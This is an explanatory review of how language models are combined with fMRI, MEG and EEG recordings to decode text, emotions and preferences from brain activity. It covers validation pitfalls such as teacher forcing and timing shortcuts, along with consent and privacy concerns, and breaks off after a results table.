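# Decoding Emotions and Preferences from Brain Signals with Language Models: Consent, Privacy and Manipulation

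## What brain signals, decoders and evaluative states are

Brain decoding estimates what a person is perceiving, saying, thinking or feeling from a recording of their brain activity. For most of its history, this meant training a computer to tell which of a few pictures or words a volunteer had just seen. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans and a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, to produce running text that followed the gist of stories their volunteers were hearing. Other groups have since used the approach with other recording devices, and some now apply it to emotions and preferences. Critics worry that a person might have no way to refuse a reading, and that someone who held the readings might use them to change what that person wants.

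A decoder is a model that takes a brain recording and outputs an estimate of what the person perceives, thinks or feels. An evaluative state is one in which a person finds something good or bad, such as an emotion, a liking, a preference or an attitude. Decoded evaluative states are harder to check than decoded speech. A researcher who plays someone a story can compare the decoder's output with the transcript, but has no equivalent record of how much the listener enjoyed the story.

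### What the devices record

Chandler argues in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) that brain data directly show only the brain's structure, blood flow, metabolism or electrical activity, so any statement about the mind is an inference.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, oxygen-rich blood flows in, and the scanner detects the resulting drop in deoxygenated haemoglobin. The method covers the whole brain in small cubes called voxels. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues, reports that the Texas study used voxels 2.6 millimetres across and took an image every two seconds. The blood response rises and falls over about ten seconds, and English speakers say two or more words a second, so each image mixes the responses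 to about twenty words.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, millisecond by millisecond. The skull smears these voltages, which makes their source hard to locate, and eye and jaw muscles add interference that can swamp the brain's signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that the same neural currents produce. The skull and scalp hardly distort these fields, so MEG matches EEG's timing and locates activity better. Conventional MEG sensors need cooling to about −269 °C inside a rigid helmet, as *The dual future of OPM-MEG* (2026) explains, and the fields are so faint that the machine needs a magnetically shielded room. Newer sensors need no cooling and fit into a wearable helmet. They normally still need the shielded room, although a few groups have begun to run them without one.

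Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen in the cortex just beneath. Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull. Surgeons lay them on the cortex, thread them into deeper tissue or insert arrays of fine needles that pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Implants give by far the best signal of any method, but only from a very small area. One speech implant in the survey had 256 microelectrodes, all in one strip of cortex that helps control the mouth and larynx.

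The table combines figures from Yang and colleagues; from *Neuro‐XR Primer* (Murray, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a guide to recording brain activity in virtual reality; and from *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation* (Margolis, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a review of equipment and access.

| Method | Detail in time | Detail in space | Cost | Use outside a laboratory |
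|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Seconds | Millimetres, whole brain | About $1 million per tesla of field strength; research scanners often have three | No; the scanner weighs tonnes and the person must lie still |
| EEG | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Hundreds of dollars for simple sets, $100,000 or more for laboratory systems | Yes, with more noise |
| MEG | Milliseconds | About 3–5 millimetres at best | The shielded room alone can cost millions | Barely; room-free systems are experimental |
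| fNIRS | Seconds | 1.5–2 centimetres, near the scalp only | Roughly $10,000–60,000 | Yes, even during sport |
| Implanted electrodes | Milliseconds | Single neurons or small groups, in one area | Neurosurgery | Yes, for a few patients |

Portable MRI scanners exist, but Margolis and colleagues report that for now they image the brain's anatomy and wiring, not its activity. An employer or a games company could therefore plausibly use EEG or fNIRS, the least informative methods. Neither measures deep structures such as the amygdala well, though these feature heavily in research on emotion. Good signals can generally be recorded only in the laboratory, except with implants. One participant in the survey by Yang and colleagues used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, idle time included.

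### Encoding models, decoders and the language model's two jobs

Many decoders begin with a model that runs the other way. An encoding model takes a stimulus, such as a story, and predicts the brain activity it will produce. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* writes the idea roughly as follows, for each voxel *v*:

R_v(S) ≈ g_v(L(S))

Here S is the story, L turns the story into lists of numbers, g_v is a weighted sum of those numbers, and R_v is the response of the voxel. Researchers once chose the numbers by hand, for example by giving a 1 to every word that describes an action and a 0 to every other word. Now they usually take the numbers from inside a language model, which represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The first use of the language model is to supply features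 that predict brain activity better than hand-made ones.

The weights differ from person to person because each brain represents meaning in slightly different places. Fitting them requires recordings from the individual, and the recording time needed is called calibration. Tang and Huth's volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, as Physics World reported. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people, found that more hours from one person improved decoding more than data from additional people did. That finding may not hold for much larger groups. The alternative to long calibration is cross-participant transfer, in which a decoder is trained mainly on other people's brain recordings and then used on a new person. The better transfer works, the less protection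 the need for calibration gives.

The second job is to make up for what the recording lacks. Twenty words leave one blurred image, and many different sentences would fit that image about equally well. The decoder therefore needs some idea of which sentences are likely in the first place. *fMRI2GES* (2025), which reconstructs a speaker's gestures from fMRI by way of text, states the standard solution using Bayes' theorem:

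P(words | recording) ∝ P(words) × P(recording | words)

The language model gives the prior, P(words), which is the probability of a sentence before considering the brain data. The encoding model gives P(recording | words), the probability of the recording if the person had heard those words. Suppose the prior favours "I walked home" over "I walked alone" by ten to one, and the recording favours "alone" by three to one. The product still favours "home" by ten to three, so the decoder outputs a fluent sentence that fits the brain data less well than the alternative.

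Decoders cannot score every possible sentence, so in practice they build text a word at a time and keep only a few partial sentences at each step. Whether the language model or the brain signal narrows the choices first affects which mistakes are possible. In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), the language model lists the 96 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) for each partial sentence, and the system keeps the 12 sequences whose features best match those it has predicted from brain activity. A word left off the language model's list cannot be chosen, however strong the neural evidence for it. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) reverses the order, using the MEG signal to narrow the vocabulary to the best-scoring words and then scoring only those with the language model.

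The decoded text will read well even when the brain recording contributes nothing. Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, replaced the fMRI input to one of their decoders with zeros and got nearly the same scores. Tests like this, which replace the recording with blanks, noise or a mismatched recording, are called no-signal controls, and a decoding score means little without one.

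### Kinds of evaluative state, and what would count as the right answer

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. An emotion category is a name for the state, such as fear, disgust or amusement. Fear and disgust are both unpleasant, so valence alone cannot distinguish them. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular person. A preference ranks one option above another. An attitude is a lasting evaluation of a person, party, brand or practice.

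Value, valence, preference and attitude can differ in the same person. A smoker who is trying to quit may pay fifteen dollars for a pack, feel miserable while smoking, prefer this brand to a cheaper one, and still disapprove of smoking. A device that output "responds positively to cigarettes" would be right about the value but wrong about the valence and the attitude, and its output would be useless to anyone who didn't know which of these it had measured.

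Subjective value can be checked most reliably, because people can back their answers with money. An experimenter asks a hungry volunteer to bid for a snack, draws a price at random, and sells the snack at that price if the bid was at least as high. The volunteer therefore does best by bidding exactly what the snack is worth to them. Researchers check a preference by having the person choose between the two options. People offered the same pair twice sometimes choose differently, which limits how accurate any decoder can be. Checking an attitude takes repeated questioning over weeks, or behavior such as a vote, so a single recording session cannot validate a decoded attitude.

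Valence and emotion category depend on ratings. The person can rate their own feeling during or just after the event, or a panel of strangers can rate a film clip and the experimenter can apply the panel's label to everyone who later watches it. The second method takes less work, but the label describes the clip rather than the viewer's feeling. A decoder could learn to recognise from activity in the visual cortex that a funeral is on the screen, and output "sad" for a viewer who feels nothing. It would be right on average without detecting any feeling. Observers can also rate the person's face, but people smile when amused, as Chandler notes, and also under stress.

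That leaves self-report as the best standard for feelings, though a flawed one. Chandler points out that some people cannot communicate, and that a drowsy person may not notice the drowsiness. Others lie for fear of stigma or the law, or are honestly mistaken. A decoder trained on self-reports learns these errors too. When its output contradicts the person, the training data give no reason to believe the decoder instead. That would take further evidence, such as what the person does next. Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, poses a milder version of the problem. Yang and colleagues observe that a prompt on a screen shows what the experimenter asked for but does not prove that the participant complied.

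### Reverse inference

Most laboratory studies of feeling induce a state and measure the brain's response. Reverse inference works in the other direction, inferring what a person feels from which brain regions are active. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) uses the amygdala to illustrate why this is difficult. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, which makes its activity poor evidence of fear.

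Activity in a brain region can be weak evidence of an emotion even when that emotion usually activates the region. In an invented example, a region is active on 80 per cent of the occasions when people are afraid and on 40 per cent of all other occasions, and people are afraid a tenth of the time. Out of 100 occasions, the region is active on 8 when people are afraid and 36 when they are not, so the chance that an activation signals fear is 8 in 44, or 18 per cent. If the region were active on only 5 per cent of the other occasions, it would be just as sensitive to fear but more selective, and the chance would rise to about 64 per cent. The chance also depends on how common fear is.

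Researchers have often published papers that infer one mental state from activity in a brain region that responds to several. Early work linked the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of the frontal lobes, to conflicting information, and many papers then treated activity there as evidence of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), later studies found that physical and mental effort activate the region without any conflict. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) adds that it responds to gains and losses of reward. When a company tests an advertisement, the same activity could come from a shopper who is torn or one who has just spotted a bargain.

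This does not mean that every reverse inference fails, a conclusion that *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls unwarranted. Decoders improve on inference from the level of activity in one region because they use the pattern across thousands of voxels. Training across many studies, the approach of *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), also helps because the model learns what else produces a given pattern. The inference is safest when the question is narrow, such as which of several objects a person is looking at. But a narrow question can also make the result look better than it is, because a decoder whose only options are fear and joy must output one of them even when the person is bored.

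A pattern that holds on average across volunteers also may not hold for a particular person, especially one much older than the volunteers. Calibrating on the individual removes this problem but takes the hours already described.

### The four steps of a harmful use

To use a decoder against a person, someone would have to get a recording, calibrate the decoder, infer a state, and act on the inference. A finding about one step rarely settles another. Experiments on refusal address recording and calibration. Studies that decode emotion or preference address inference. They can succeed in volunteers who lay still for hours without implying that anyone could do the same to an unwilling person. Experiments with brain stimulation and neurofeedback, which rewards people for producing a target brain pattern, test whether acting on the brain can change what a person likes or feels. Audits of headsets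 show how much recording already happens.

The need for cooperation makes the early steps harder but not impossible. Some people need an implant for medical reasons, and Chandler adds that an insurance discount, access to a game or a condition of employment can fairly easily induce others to cooperate. Calibration is unnecessary if cross-participant transfer works well enough, or if the decoder's user wants to predict a market rather than any one person in it. At the inference step, a decoder has to outperform predictions from data already available, which for a retailer includes the customer's past purchases.

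People can act on an inference even if it is unsound. Since at least 2002, courts and investigators in India have used an EEG technique called brain mapping to judge whether suspects recognise details of a crime, despite vigorous criticism from Indian forensic scientists. Chandler attributes its appeal partly to the hope that it might reduce police brutality and clear people the police have falsely accused. In two of the cases Chandler describes, the accused themselves asked for scientific testing.

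## Experiments that turn brain recordings into text

Researchers trying to turn brain recordings into continuous text usually compare their work with the Texas group's 2023 decoder. Since then, the same group has reduced the scanner time needed for each new person. Others have decoded descriptions of remembered videos, and a team at Meta has recovered typed sentences with far fewer wrong words.

### The 2023 decoder, step by step

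Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, built a separate decoder for each of three people from fMRI recordings made while that person listened to 16 hours of stories. They first fitted an encoding model to predict each person's recordings from the word features of an early GPT language model, delayed by several seconds because the blood response is slow. They kept the 10,000 voxels that the encoding model predicted best.

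To decode a new recording, the program guesses text and checks the guesses against the brain data. It holds up to 200 partial transcripts at a time. A simpler model estimates, from activity in areas that handle hearing and speech, when new words arrive. For each new word, the program then does the following:

1. The language model proposes continuations for every partial transcript, using only words it rates as likely in that context.
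2. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended transcript would have produced.
3. The program compares the predictions with the recording, keeps the 200 transcripts that fit best and drops the rest.

The language model proposes possible text and the brain recording only ranks it, a procedure called beam search. The output may therefore keep the gist of a passage but lose its wording.

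The team tested each decoder on a story the person had not heard before. Their main metric, BERTScore, measures how close two texts are in meaning by comparing a language model's representations of their words. They set the chance level using text that the language model generated without brain data. The decoded text beat chance at 72 to 82 per cent of the moments in the story, depending on the person, but the margin was small. Average BERTScores were about 0.81, against 0.79 for the text generated without brain data and 0.88 for a version of the story translated into Mandarin and back. The decoders therefore covered between a fifth and a quarter of the distance from chance to a good paraphrase. Their word error rates were 92 to 94 per cent, barely better than the 96 per cent for chance.

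The decoded transcripts make these scores easier to interpret. In the test story, a woman jumps out of a car at a red light to get away from someone with a violent temper. Where she says "i had no shoes on i was crying i had no wallet", the third participant's decoder produced "i was crying i didn't have my purse". For the same ten seconds, the first participant's decoder described a woman with "a lot of anxiety issues", and the second's described someone with a girlfriend who didn't mind at all. Later the narrator meets a stranger who washes dogs for a living and wants to be a vet. The decoders turned this into a doctorate in art history, a job in electrical work and some teaching. All three recovered the general subject of study and work but not the detail about dogs.

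The decoders captured the narrator's feelings unevenly. When she describes a silent and lovely night, two of the three decoders produced text about a beautiful day or evening. Twenty seconds later, when she is enjoying a few hours of freedom and the absence of anger, the second participant's decoder produced "to my great pain and regret". Someone who read only that decoded passage would have thought she was unhappy.

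The same decoders also worked, to a degree, on material without sound. The volunteers silently imagined telling five one-minute stories, and told the same stories aloud outside the scanner to provide transcripts. For all three people, the decoded text was always closer to the right transcript than to the other four, whereas guessing would be right one time in five. The volunteers also watched four short films without sound, and the decoded text resembled the films' audio descriptions for blind viewers more than chance would predict. Matching a story to one of five transcripts is much easier than transcribing it, but these results mean that the decoder picks up something that hearing, imagining and watching have in common.

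Extra hours of training data helped the decoders less and less. Tang and colleagues used simulated brain responses to check that this levelling-off was not simply caused by overlap in scanning sessions between their smaller and larger training sets. It is also not settled that fMRI decoders are best at meaning. In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, the decoders captured syntactic features better than semantic ones and did worse on sentences with complex syntax or rich meaning. That study did not use the Texas method of scoring the language model's guesses, so its result may not apply to decoders that do.

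### Moving a decoder to a new brain

In 2023, a decoder trained on other people's brain recordings performed barely above chance on a new person. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, improved on this by first converting the new person's brain activity into the activity another person's brain would have shown.

Suppose Ben has already spent hours in the scanner and has a working decoder, and Anna is new. Anna and Ben watch the same film, so the researchers have recordings of two brains responding to the same moments. For each voxel *j* in Ben's brain, they fit a linear model that predicts its activity from Anna's voxels:

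b_j(t) ≈ Σ_i w_ji × a_i(t)

Here a_i(t) is the activity of Anna's voxel *i* at time *t*, b_j(t) is the activity of Ben's voxel *j* at the same time, and the weight w_ji is how much Anna's voxel *i* contributes to the prediction of Ben's voxel *j*. Anna then listens to a new story. The fitted weights convert her activity into a prediction of Ben's, and Ben's decoder turns the prediction into text. Anna supplied no language data for training.

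Tang and Huth tested transferring decoders between people with three participants. They decoded each participant using the other two as references, and combined the two references' results to reduce the effect of individual differences. Each reference decoder was trained on brain recordings from 10 hours of stories. For the new person, they varied the amount of alignment data from about eight minutes up to 128 minutes of stories or 64 minutes of silent films. With the same amount of data from the new person, the transferred decoder always did better than one trained on that person alone.

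Transferred decoders were still considerably less accurate. After 70 minutes of alignment, they scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance when the alignment used stories and 8.3 when it used silent films. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own recordings scored 15.3. Transfer therefore reached a little over half the score with about an eighth of the scanner time. These scores measure how reliably the output beats chance, not how much of the story was recovered.

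A fuller version appeared in *Current Biology* as *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025). In most regions of the cortex, alignment with films worked about as well as alignment with stories. The researchers also removed one brain region at a time from the new person's data, to imitate stroke damage, and found that the decoders did not depend on any single region. All the volunteers were healthy, so this still needs to be tested in people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. The university's announcement, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), describes "similar decoding" after about an hour of training, which somewhat overstates the result, judging by the 2024 figures.

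For consent, what the person does during the hour matters more than the time it takes. Tang and Huth point out that when alignment uses one kind of material and decoding targets another, people can no longer tell from the data they provide what someone could decode. For example, a volunteer who agreed to watch silent cartoons has, in effect, calibrated a decoder of heard stories. That person would still have to get back into a scanner before anyone could use it, and Airhart adds that volunteers who resist by thinking about something else make the output unusable.

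### Describing videos that people see or remember

The Texas decoders learned from spoken stories, but Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, left language out of the training recordings. Six Japanese volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and, according to PsyPost, watched thousands of short silent clips. Other people had written 20 captions for each clip, and a language model converted the captions into numbers that represent their meaning. For each volunteer, Horikawa fitted a linear model that predicts those numbers from activity across the whole brain.

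To turn the predicted numbers back into text, the program searches for a sentence that matches them. It starts from a meaningless placeholder and improves it over 100 rounds. In each round it blanks out some words or inserts new blanks, and a second language model fills the blanks with words that suit the surrounding text. The program then computes the numbers for every candidate sentence and keeps the candidates whose numbers are closest to those decoded from the brain. This method can revise any part of the sentence at any time, unlike the Texas decoder, which writes from left to right and cannot go back to change a word.

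Horikawa scored the descriptions with a program that compares each one with the captions of 100 clips and succeeds if the clip the volunteer watched matches best. Chance is 1 per cent, and the method reached about 50 per cent for all six people. Each volunteer had seen every test clip five times, and Horikawa averaged the five recordings to reduce noise. In a separate task, volunteers read a short verbal cue and then recalled a clip from memory. The same decoders, trained only on watching, picked out the recalled clip from 100 nearly 40 per cent of the time for the most proficient volunteers, though results varied a good deal between people. Even a single act of recall, without averaging, gave readable descriptions and reasonable accuracy.

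Horikawa tested in two ways whether the language model had written the sentences from only a few keywords supplied by the brain. Scrambling the word order of the descriptions made the clip harder to identify from them, so the order carried information. Decoders trained on captions with shuffled words produced jumbled text that still contained relevant words, although the language model filling the blanks was the same. The coherence must therefore come largely from what the decoder learned to read from brain activity.

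This only partly answers the objection, because the clips came from the web and mostly showed ordinary events. Horikawa concedes that the study cannot show whether the method would correctly describe a man biting a dog or would describe the more common event of a dog biting a man.

Blood flow responds slowly, so some of the activity during recall could also come from reading the verbal cue a few seconds earlier. To check, Horikawa decoded activity from the preparation period, when volunteers were reading the cue, and accuracy fell close to chance for most of them. Reading the cue alone does not seem to account for the result.

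Accuracy for watched clips also stayed near 50 per cent when Horikawa excluded the brain's language regions, so a person need not put a scene into words for the method to describe it. The descriptions contain almost nothing about how the person felt, because Horikawa had instructed the caption writers to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions. If one volunteer had found a clip funny and another disgusting, the decoder would have learned the same caption for both. Horikawa suggests training on the volunteers' own reports, which might bring impressions and emotions into the output.

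### Typed sentences

Researchers at Meta used MEG and EEG instead of the slower fMRI, and had people type. Typing records exactly which keys the person pressed and when.

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Brain2Qwerty system, and *Nature Neuroscience* published the paper in 2026. The study recorded 35 healthy volunteers in Spain, 20 with MEG and 20 with EEG, including five who did both. According to *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, each volunteer read a Spanish sentence of five to eight words, shown one word at a time, then waited and typed it from memory without seeing what they typed. The MEG recordings covered about 5,100 sentences, or roughly 250 per person.

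The system works in three stages. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signal, takes the half-second of recording around each key press and estimates which character was typed. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then revises the estimates for the whole sentence together. Finally, a language model corrects the spelling. In the published version, the average character error rate was 29 per cent with MEG and 65 per cent with EEG, according to i-SCOOP. In the preprint, the rates were 32 and 67 per cent.

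The first version was given the time of each keypress, so it could in principle have exploited the rhythm of the typing. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replaced the MEG signal with synthetic data that kept the timing. Accuracy, averaged so that rare letters count as much as common ones, fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent, where chance is 3.45 per cent. Most of the original score therefore came from the brain recording.

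Much of what the system decodes is probably finger movement. Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech* reported that when the system gets a letter wrong, it tends to choose one near the correct key on the keyboard. This makes it an unlikely tool for spying, since anyone who could get a person to type in a MEG scanner could log the keys instead.

Version 2, from June 2026, does not use the exact time of each key press. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for 10 hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39 per cent, whereas a decoder that output unrelated sentences would get nearly every word wrong. The best participant's rate was 22 per cent, according to the news site The Decoder, and half of that person's sentences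 had at most one wrong word.

Madishetty (2026), in *Myovox*, a paper on reading speech from the muscles of the face, sets out what each stage of version 2 contributes:

| Stage | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, turning MEG into characters | 55% | 28% |
| With an n-gram model, which scores short runs of text by how common they are | 43% | Not given |
| With a large language model trained further on the brain data | 39% | 31% |

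The encoder alone gets 45 per cent of words right, about three-quarters of the words the full system gets right. The share that comes purely from brain activity is somewhat smaller, because an encoder trained on sentences can also learn which letters tend to follow which. The large language model receives the encoder's characters along with estimates of each word's meaning, also decoded from the MEG signal. With the characters alone, it improved on the encoder by only about six percentage points, so the meaning estimates seem to matter a good deal.

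The final stage also improves word accuracy but slightly reduces character accuracy. If the encoder outputs "hpuse" for "house", only one letter is wrong and a reader can spot the error. If the language model then changes "hpuse" to "castle", nearly every letter is wrong but the sentence still reads well. Across all the sentences, the model corrects more words than it ruins, but the remaining errors are harder to notice.

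Version 2 is no better than version 1 in character accuracy, although it works under harder conditions. Its word accuracy has improved: The Next Web (2026) reported around 48 per cent for the first version and 61 per cent for the second. The volunteers and sentences differed, so the comparison is rough.

Zhang and colleagues found that each doubling of the recordings improved accuracy by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The encoder got about half the characters wrong with 20 hours of recordings pooled across people and about a quarter wrong with 90 hours. Models trained on one person's recordings alone did markedly worse than models trained on all nine people's. Version 2 had 10 hours of recordings from everyone it decoded, so these findings don't show that it could work without a person's own hours in the scanner, or how well it would decode a tenth person.

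The result also does not extend to language that people hear. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports that the best earlier word error rate for full sentences of heard speech was 88 per cent, even though researchers now have more than 50 hours of MEG from a single listener. One hearing of a sentence gives a weak signal, so researchers usually have to combine several recordings of the same words to get a usable result. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested word decoding on 723 people and found reading easier to decode than listening, and MEG easier than EEG.

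Typing is a poor fit for the medical purpose Meta gives for the work, because the intended users have lost the ability to speak or move, while the system learns from the movements of people who type normally. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding heard speech, states that there is no clear path from typing-based decoding to patients who cannot move their fingers. Paralysed people can still attempt to type, but these experiments did not test whether the attempt produces a signal the system could use.

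### Willing volunteers and known content

Yang and colleagues caution against pooling these scores because picking the right item from a list, recovering the gist and transcribing exact words are different tasks, even when all three produce text. The studies also differ in how much they required of each participant.

| Study and task | People | Recording per person | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
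| Tang and colleagues: heard story | 3 | 16 hours of fMRI | 92–94% of words wrong; gist above chance at 72–82% of moments | 96% of words wrong |
| Tang and Huth: heard story, decoder from other people | 3 | 70 minutes of fMRI during silent films | 8.3 standard deviations above chance | 0 |
| Horikawa: watched clips | 6 | Thousands of clips in fMRI | About 50% identified | 1% |
| Horikawa: recalled clips | 6 | No further training | Up to nearly 40% identified | 1% |
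| Lévy and colleagues: typing | 20 with MEG | About 250 sentences | 29% of characters wrong | About 97% wrong for a guess at one character |
| Zhang and colleagues: typing | 9 | 10 hours of MEG | 39% of words wrong | Nearly 100% wrong |

All participants in the studies in the table were willing volunteers. They kept still, paid attention, and in the harder tasks did mental work on request, such as imagining a story or holding a sentence in memory. The method relied on their cooperation, because a recording is mislabeled if the participant's mind has wandered, and training on it introduces errors into the decoder.

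In every case, the researchers also knew what the decoder should produce, or had prompted it. They chose the stories and clips, cued the recall and supplied the sentences for version 1 of Brain2Qwerty. Even the imagined stories had a transcript, because the volunteers told them aloud. Without such a record, nobody could train or score a decoder. A decoder trained this way would still output fluent text if it were run on a person's unprompted thoughts, but the experiments give no error rate for that use.

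Horikawa proposes decoding mind wandering or dreams next and comparing the output with people's reports of what they had been thinking. These reports would be the only standard for judging the decoder, as they already are for feelings. If the decoded text and a report disagreed, researchers would have to decide whether the decoder was wrong or the dreamer had forgotten the dream.

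## EEG decoders and tests with the brain signal removed

The most accurate decoders so far used fMRI or MEG machines, which are confined to laboratories. Consumer headsets record EEG, so the risk from everyday devices depends largely on how much language decoders can recover from EEG. In Meta's typing experiments, they recovered much less from EEG than from MEG. But other researchers had already published seemingly good results from the EEG of people who were only reading.

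### The early claims and the noise test

Most of this work used ZuCo, a public set of EEG recordings from 30 people who read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while an eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. Researchers can use the gaze data to cut the EEG into one piece per word. In 2022, Wang and Ji fed these pieces to BART, a language model that could already write English, and trained it to output the sentence the person was reading. They measured success partly with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the true sentence. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and Ji's system scored about 40 per cent and a successor called DeWave scored 41.

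Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, showed that the EEG contributed almost nothing to these scores. The evaluations had used teacher forcing, in which the program receives the correct preceding words at each step and only has to guess the next one. A language model given "The ending was a complete waste of" will guess "time" without any brain recording. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train a language model, but it is not a valid test of decoding, because a program decoding an unknown thought would not have the correct preceding words.

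The team then replaced the EEG with random numbers during training, testing or both. The table gives the BLEU-1 scores for BART.

| Trained on | Tested on | With the correct preceding words | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3% | 13.7% |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.3% | 13.9% |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.7% | 14.2% |

A language model that had never received a brain recording did as well as one that had. The results were similar for two other language models.

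One test sentence was a lukewarm review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. With the correct preceding words, the program produced a broken sentence with "bad" in it three times, and it produced exactly the same sentence from random numbers. Someone who saw only the output from the EEG might have concluded that the reader hated the film. Without the correct preceding words, the program produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" from the EEG, and text about a man with a political science degree from random numbers.

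### What EEG yields under stricter tests

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models and again found no statistically detectable difference between real EEG and noise on ZuCo. They attribute this partly to the dataset. EEG drifts between sessions as electrodes shift and attention varies, and ZuCo lacks the repeated readings of the same sentences that would let a model learn which part of the signal is related to the sentence.

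They therefore recorded volunteers with a 128-electrode cap over eight days. In each trial, the person read a sentence word by word and then silently recalled it, intending to say the words without speaking. One set of sentences came up 4 times and another 16 times. The researchers scored each model by how well the numbers it computed from the EEG correlated with the numbers a language model assigns to the true sentence. Depending on the model, real EEG gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.17, and noise gave 0.01 to 0.07.

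This result is evidence that inner speech leaves a faint trace in EEG. The signal varied far more with the person and the day than with the sentence being recalled. The result may also overstate how well a decoder would work on new thoughts, because each recall came straight after reading the sentence. The same sentences also recurred across sessions, so a model could have recognised some from training.

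Other groups have given EEG decoders an easier task. *Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) decodes a few keywords from a list of 100 and has a language model write a sentence around them. Choosing seven words from that list takes about 47 bits of information (one bit answers a yes-or-no question), while a twenty-word sentence from the same list takes at least 133. On ZuCo, the right sentence was among the system's top five choices 67.6 per cent of the time, and control tests showed that the keywords carried information the language model could not have supplied. However, the system chose from a fixed pool of sentences and relied on an eye tracker to divide the EEG into words.

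The study closest to a consumer device is Jain (2026), *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, which used 19 dry electrodes. One person read about 240,000 words, flashed one at a time, over about 49 hours. The typeface changed at random to make the decoder rely less on word shape. The decoder's ten best guesses included the right word reliably more often than chance, even for rarer words, and its results kept improving with more data. Removing the electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head cut the gain over chance by about a third, which suggests that part of the signal reflected how the words looked. Jain used reading as a stand-in for spontaneous inner speech because inner speech leaves no transcript to train on.

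Some researchers have also tried to stop the language model from inventing text. GLIM, an earlier system that didn't use teacher forcing, still wrote fluent sentences when Wang and colleagues gave it pure noise. Their own system, SemKey, first estimates four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its sentiment, its topic, its length and how surprising its words are. The language model then has to draw on the EEG for every word it writes. Given noise, SemKey produces a jumble, so users can see that it has failed. Its sentiment estimate has only two values, neutral and not neutral, and describes the sentence on the screen, not the reader's opinion, so a person who loved a film and a person who hated it would get the same label for reading the same review.

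### The timing shortcut

Testing a decoder with noise shows whether it ignores its input. A simple noise test may miss a decoder that uses something in its input other than brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, published in September 2026 by Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones of the University of Oxford, describes such a case in the word decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues, which many later studies have adopted.

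That decoder works from recordings of people listening to speech. It is given the time each word began and extracts the three-second window of signal that follows. A neural network processes all the windows from a sentence together and estimates the meaning of each word, and the program picks the candidate word with the closest meaning. In the original study, processing the windows together improved accuracy by an average of 50 per cent compared with processing them one at a time.

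People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. Suppose "the" begins at 0 seconds and the next word at 0.15 seconds. The first window, x₁, runs from 0 to 3 seconds and the second, x₂, from 0.15 to 3.15. Wherever they overlap, they contain the same signal, shifted:

x₁(t + 0.15) = x₂(t)

A network that detects the shift between neighbouring windows can calculate that the first word lasted about 0.15 seconds, which rules out most of the vocabulary. In the Oxford data, neighbouring windows shared 91 per cent of their samples on average, and the time from one word to the next correlated at 0.90 with the length of the word.

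Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG recording with artificial pulses unrelated to the words and cut windows from the pulses at the true word times. The decoder had to choose among the 50 most frequent words, and each word counted equally in the score.

| What the decoder received | Words right |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, windows processed together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, windows processed together | 22.0% |
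| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each window processed separately | 9.5% |
| A separate artificial signal for each window, so no overlap | 5.8% |
| Guessing | 2% |

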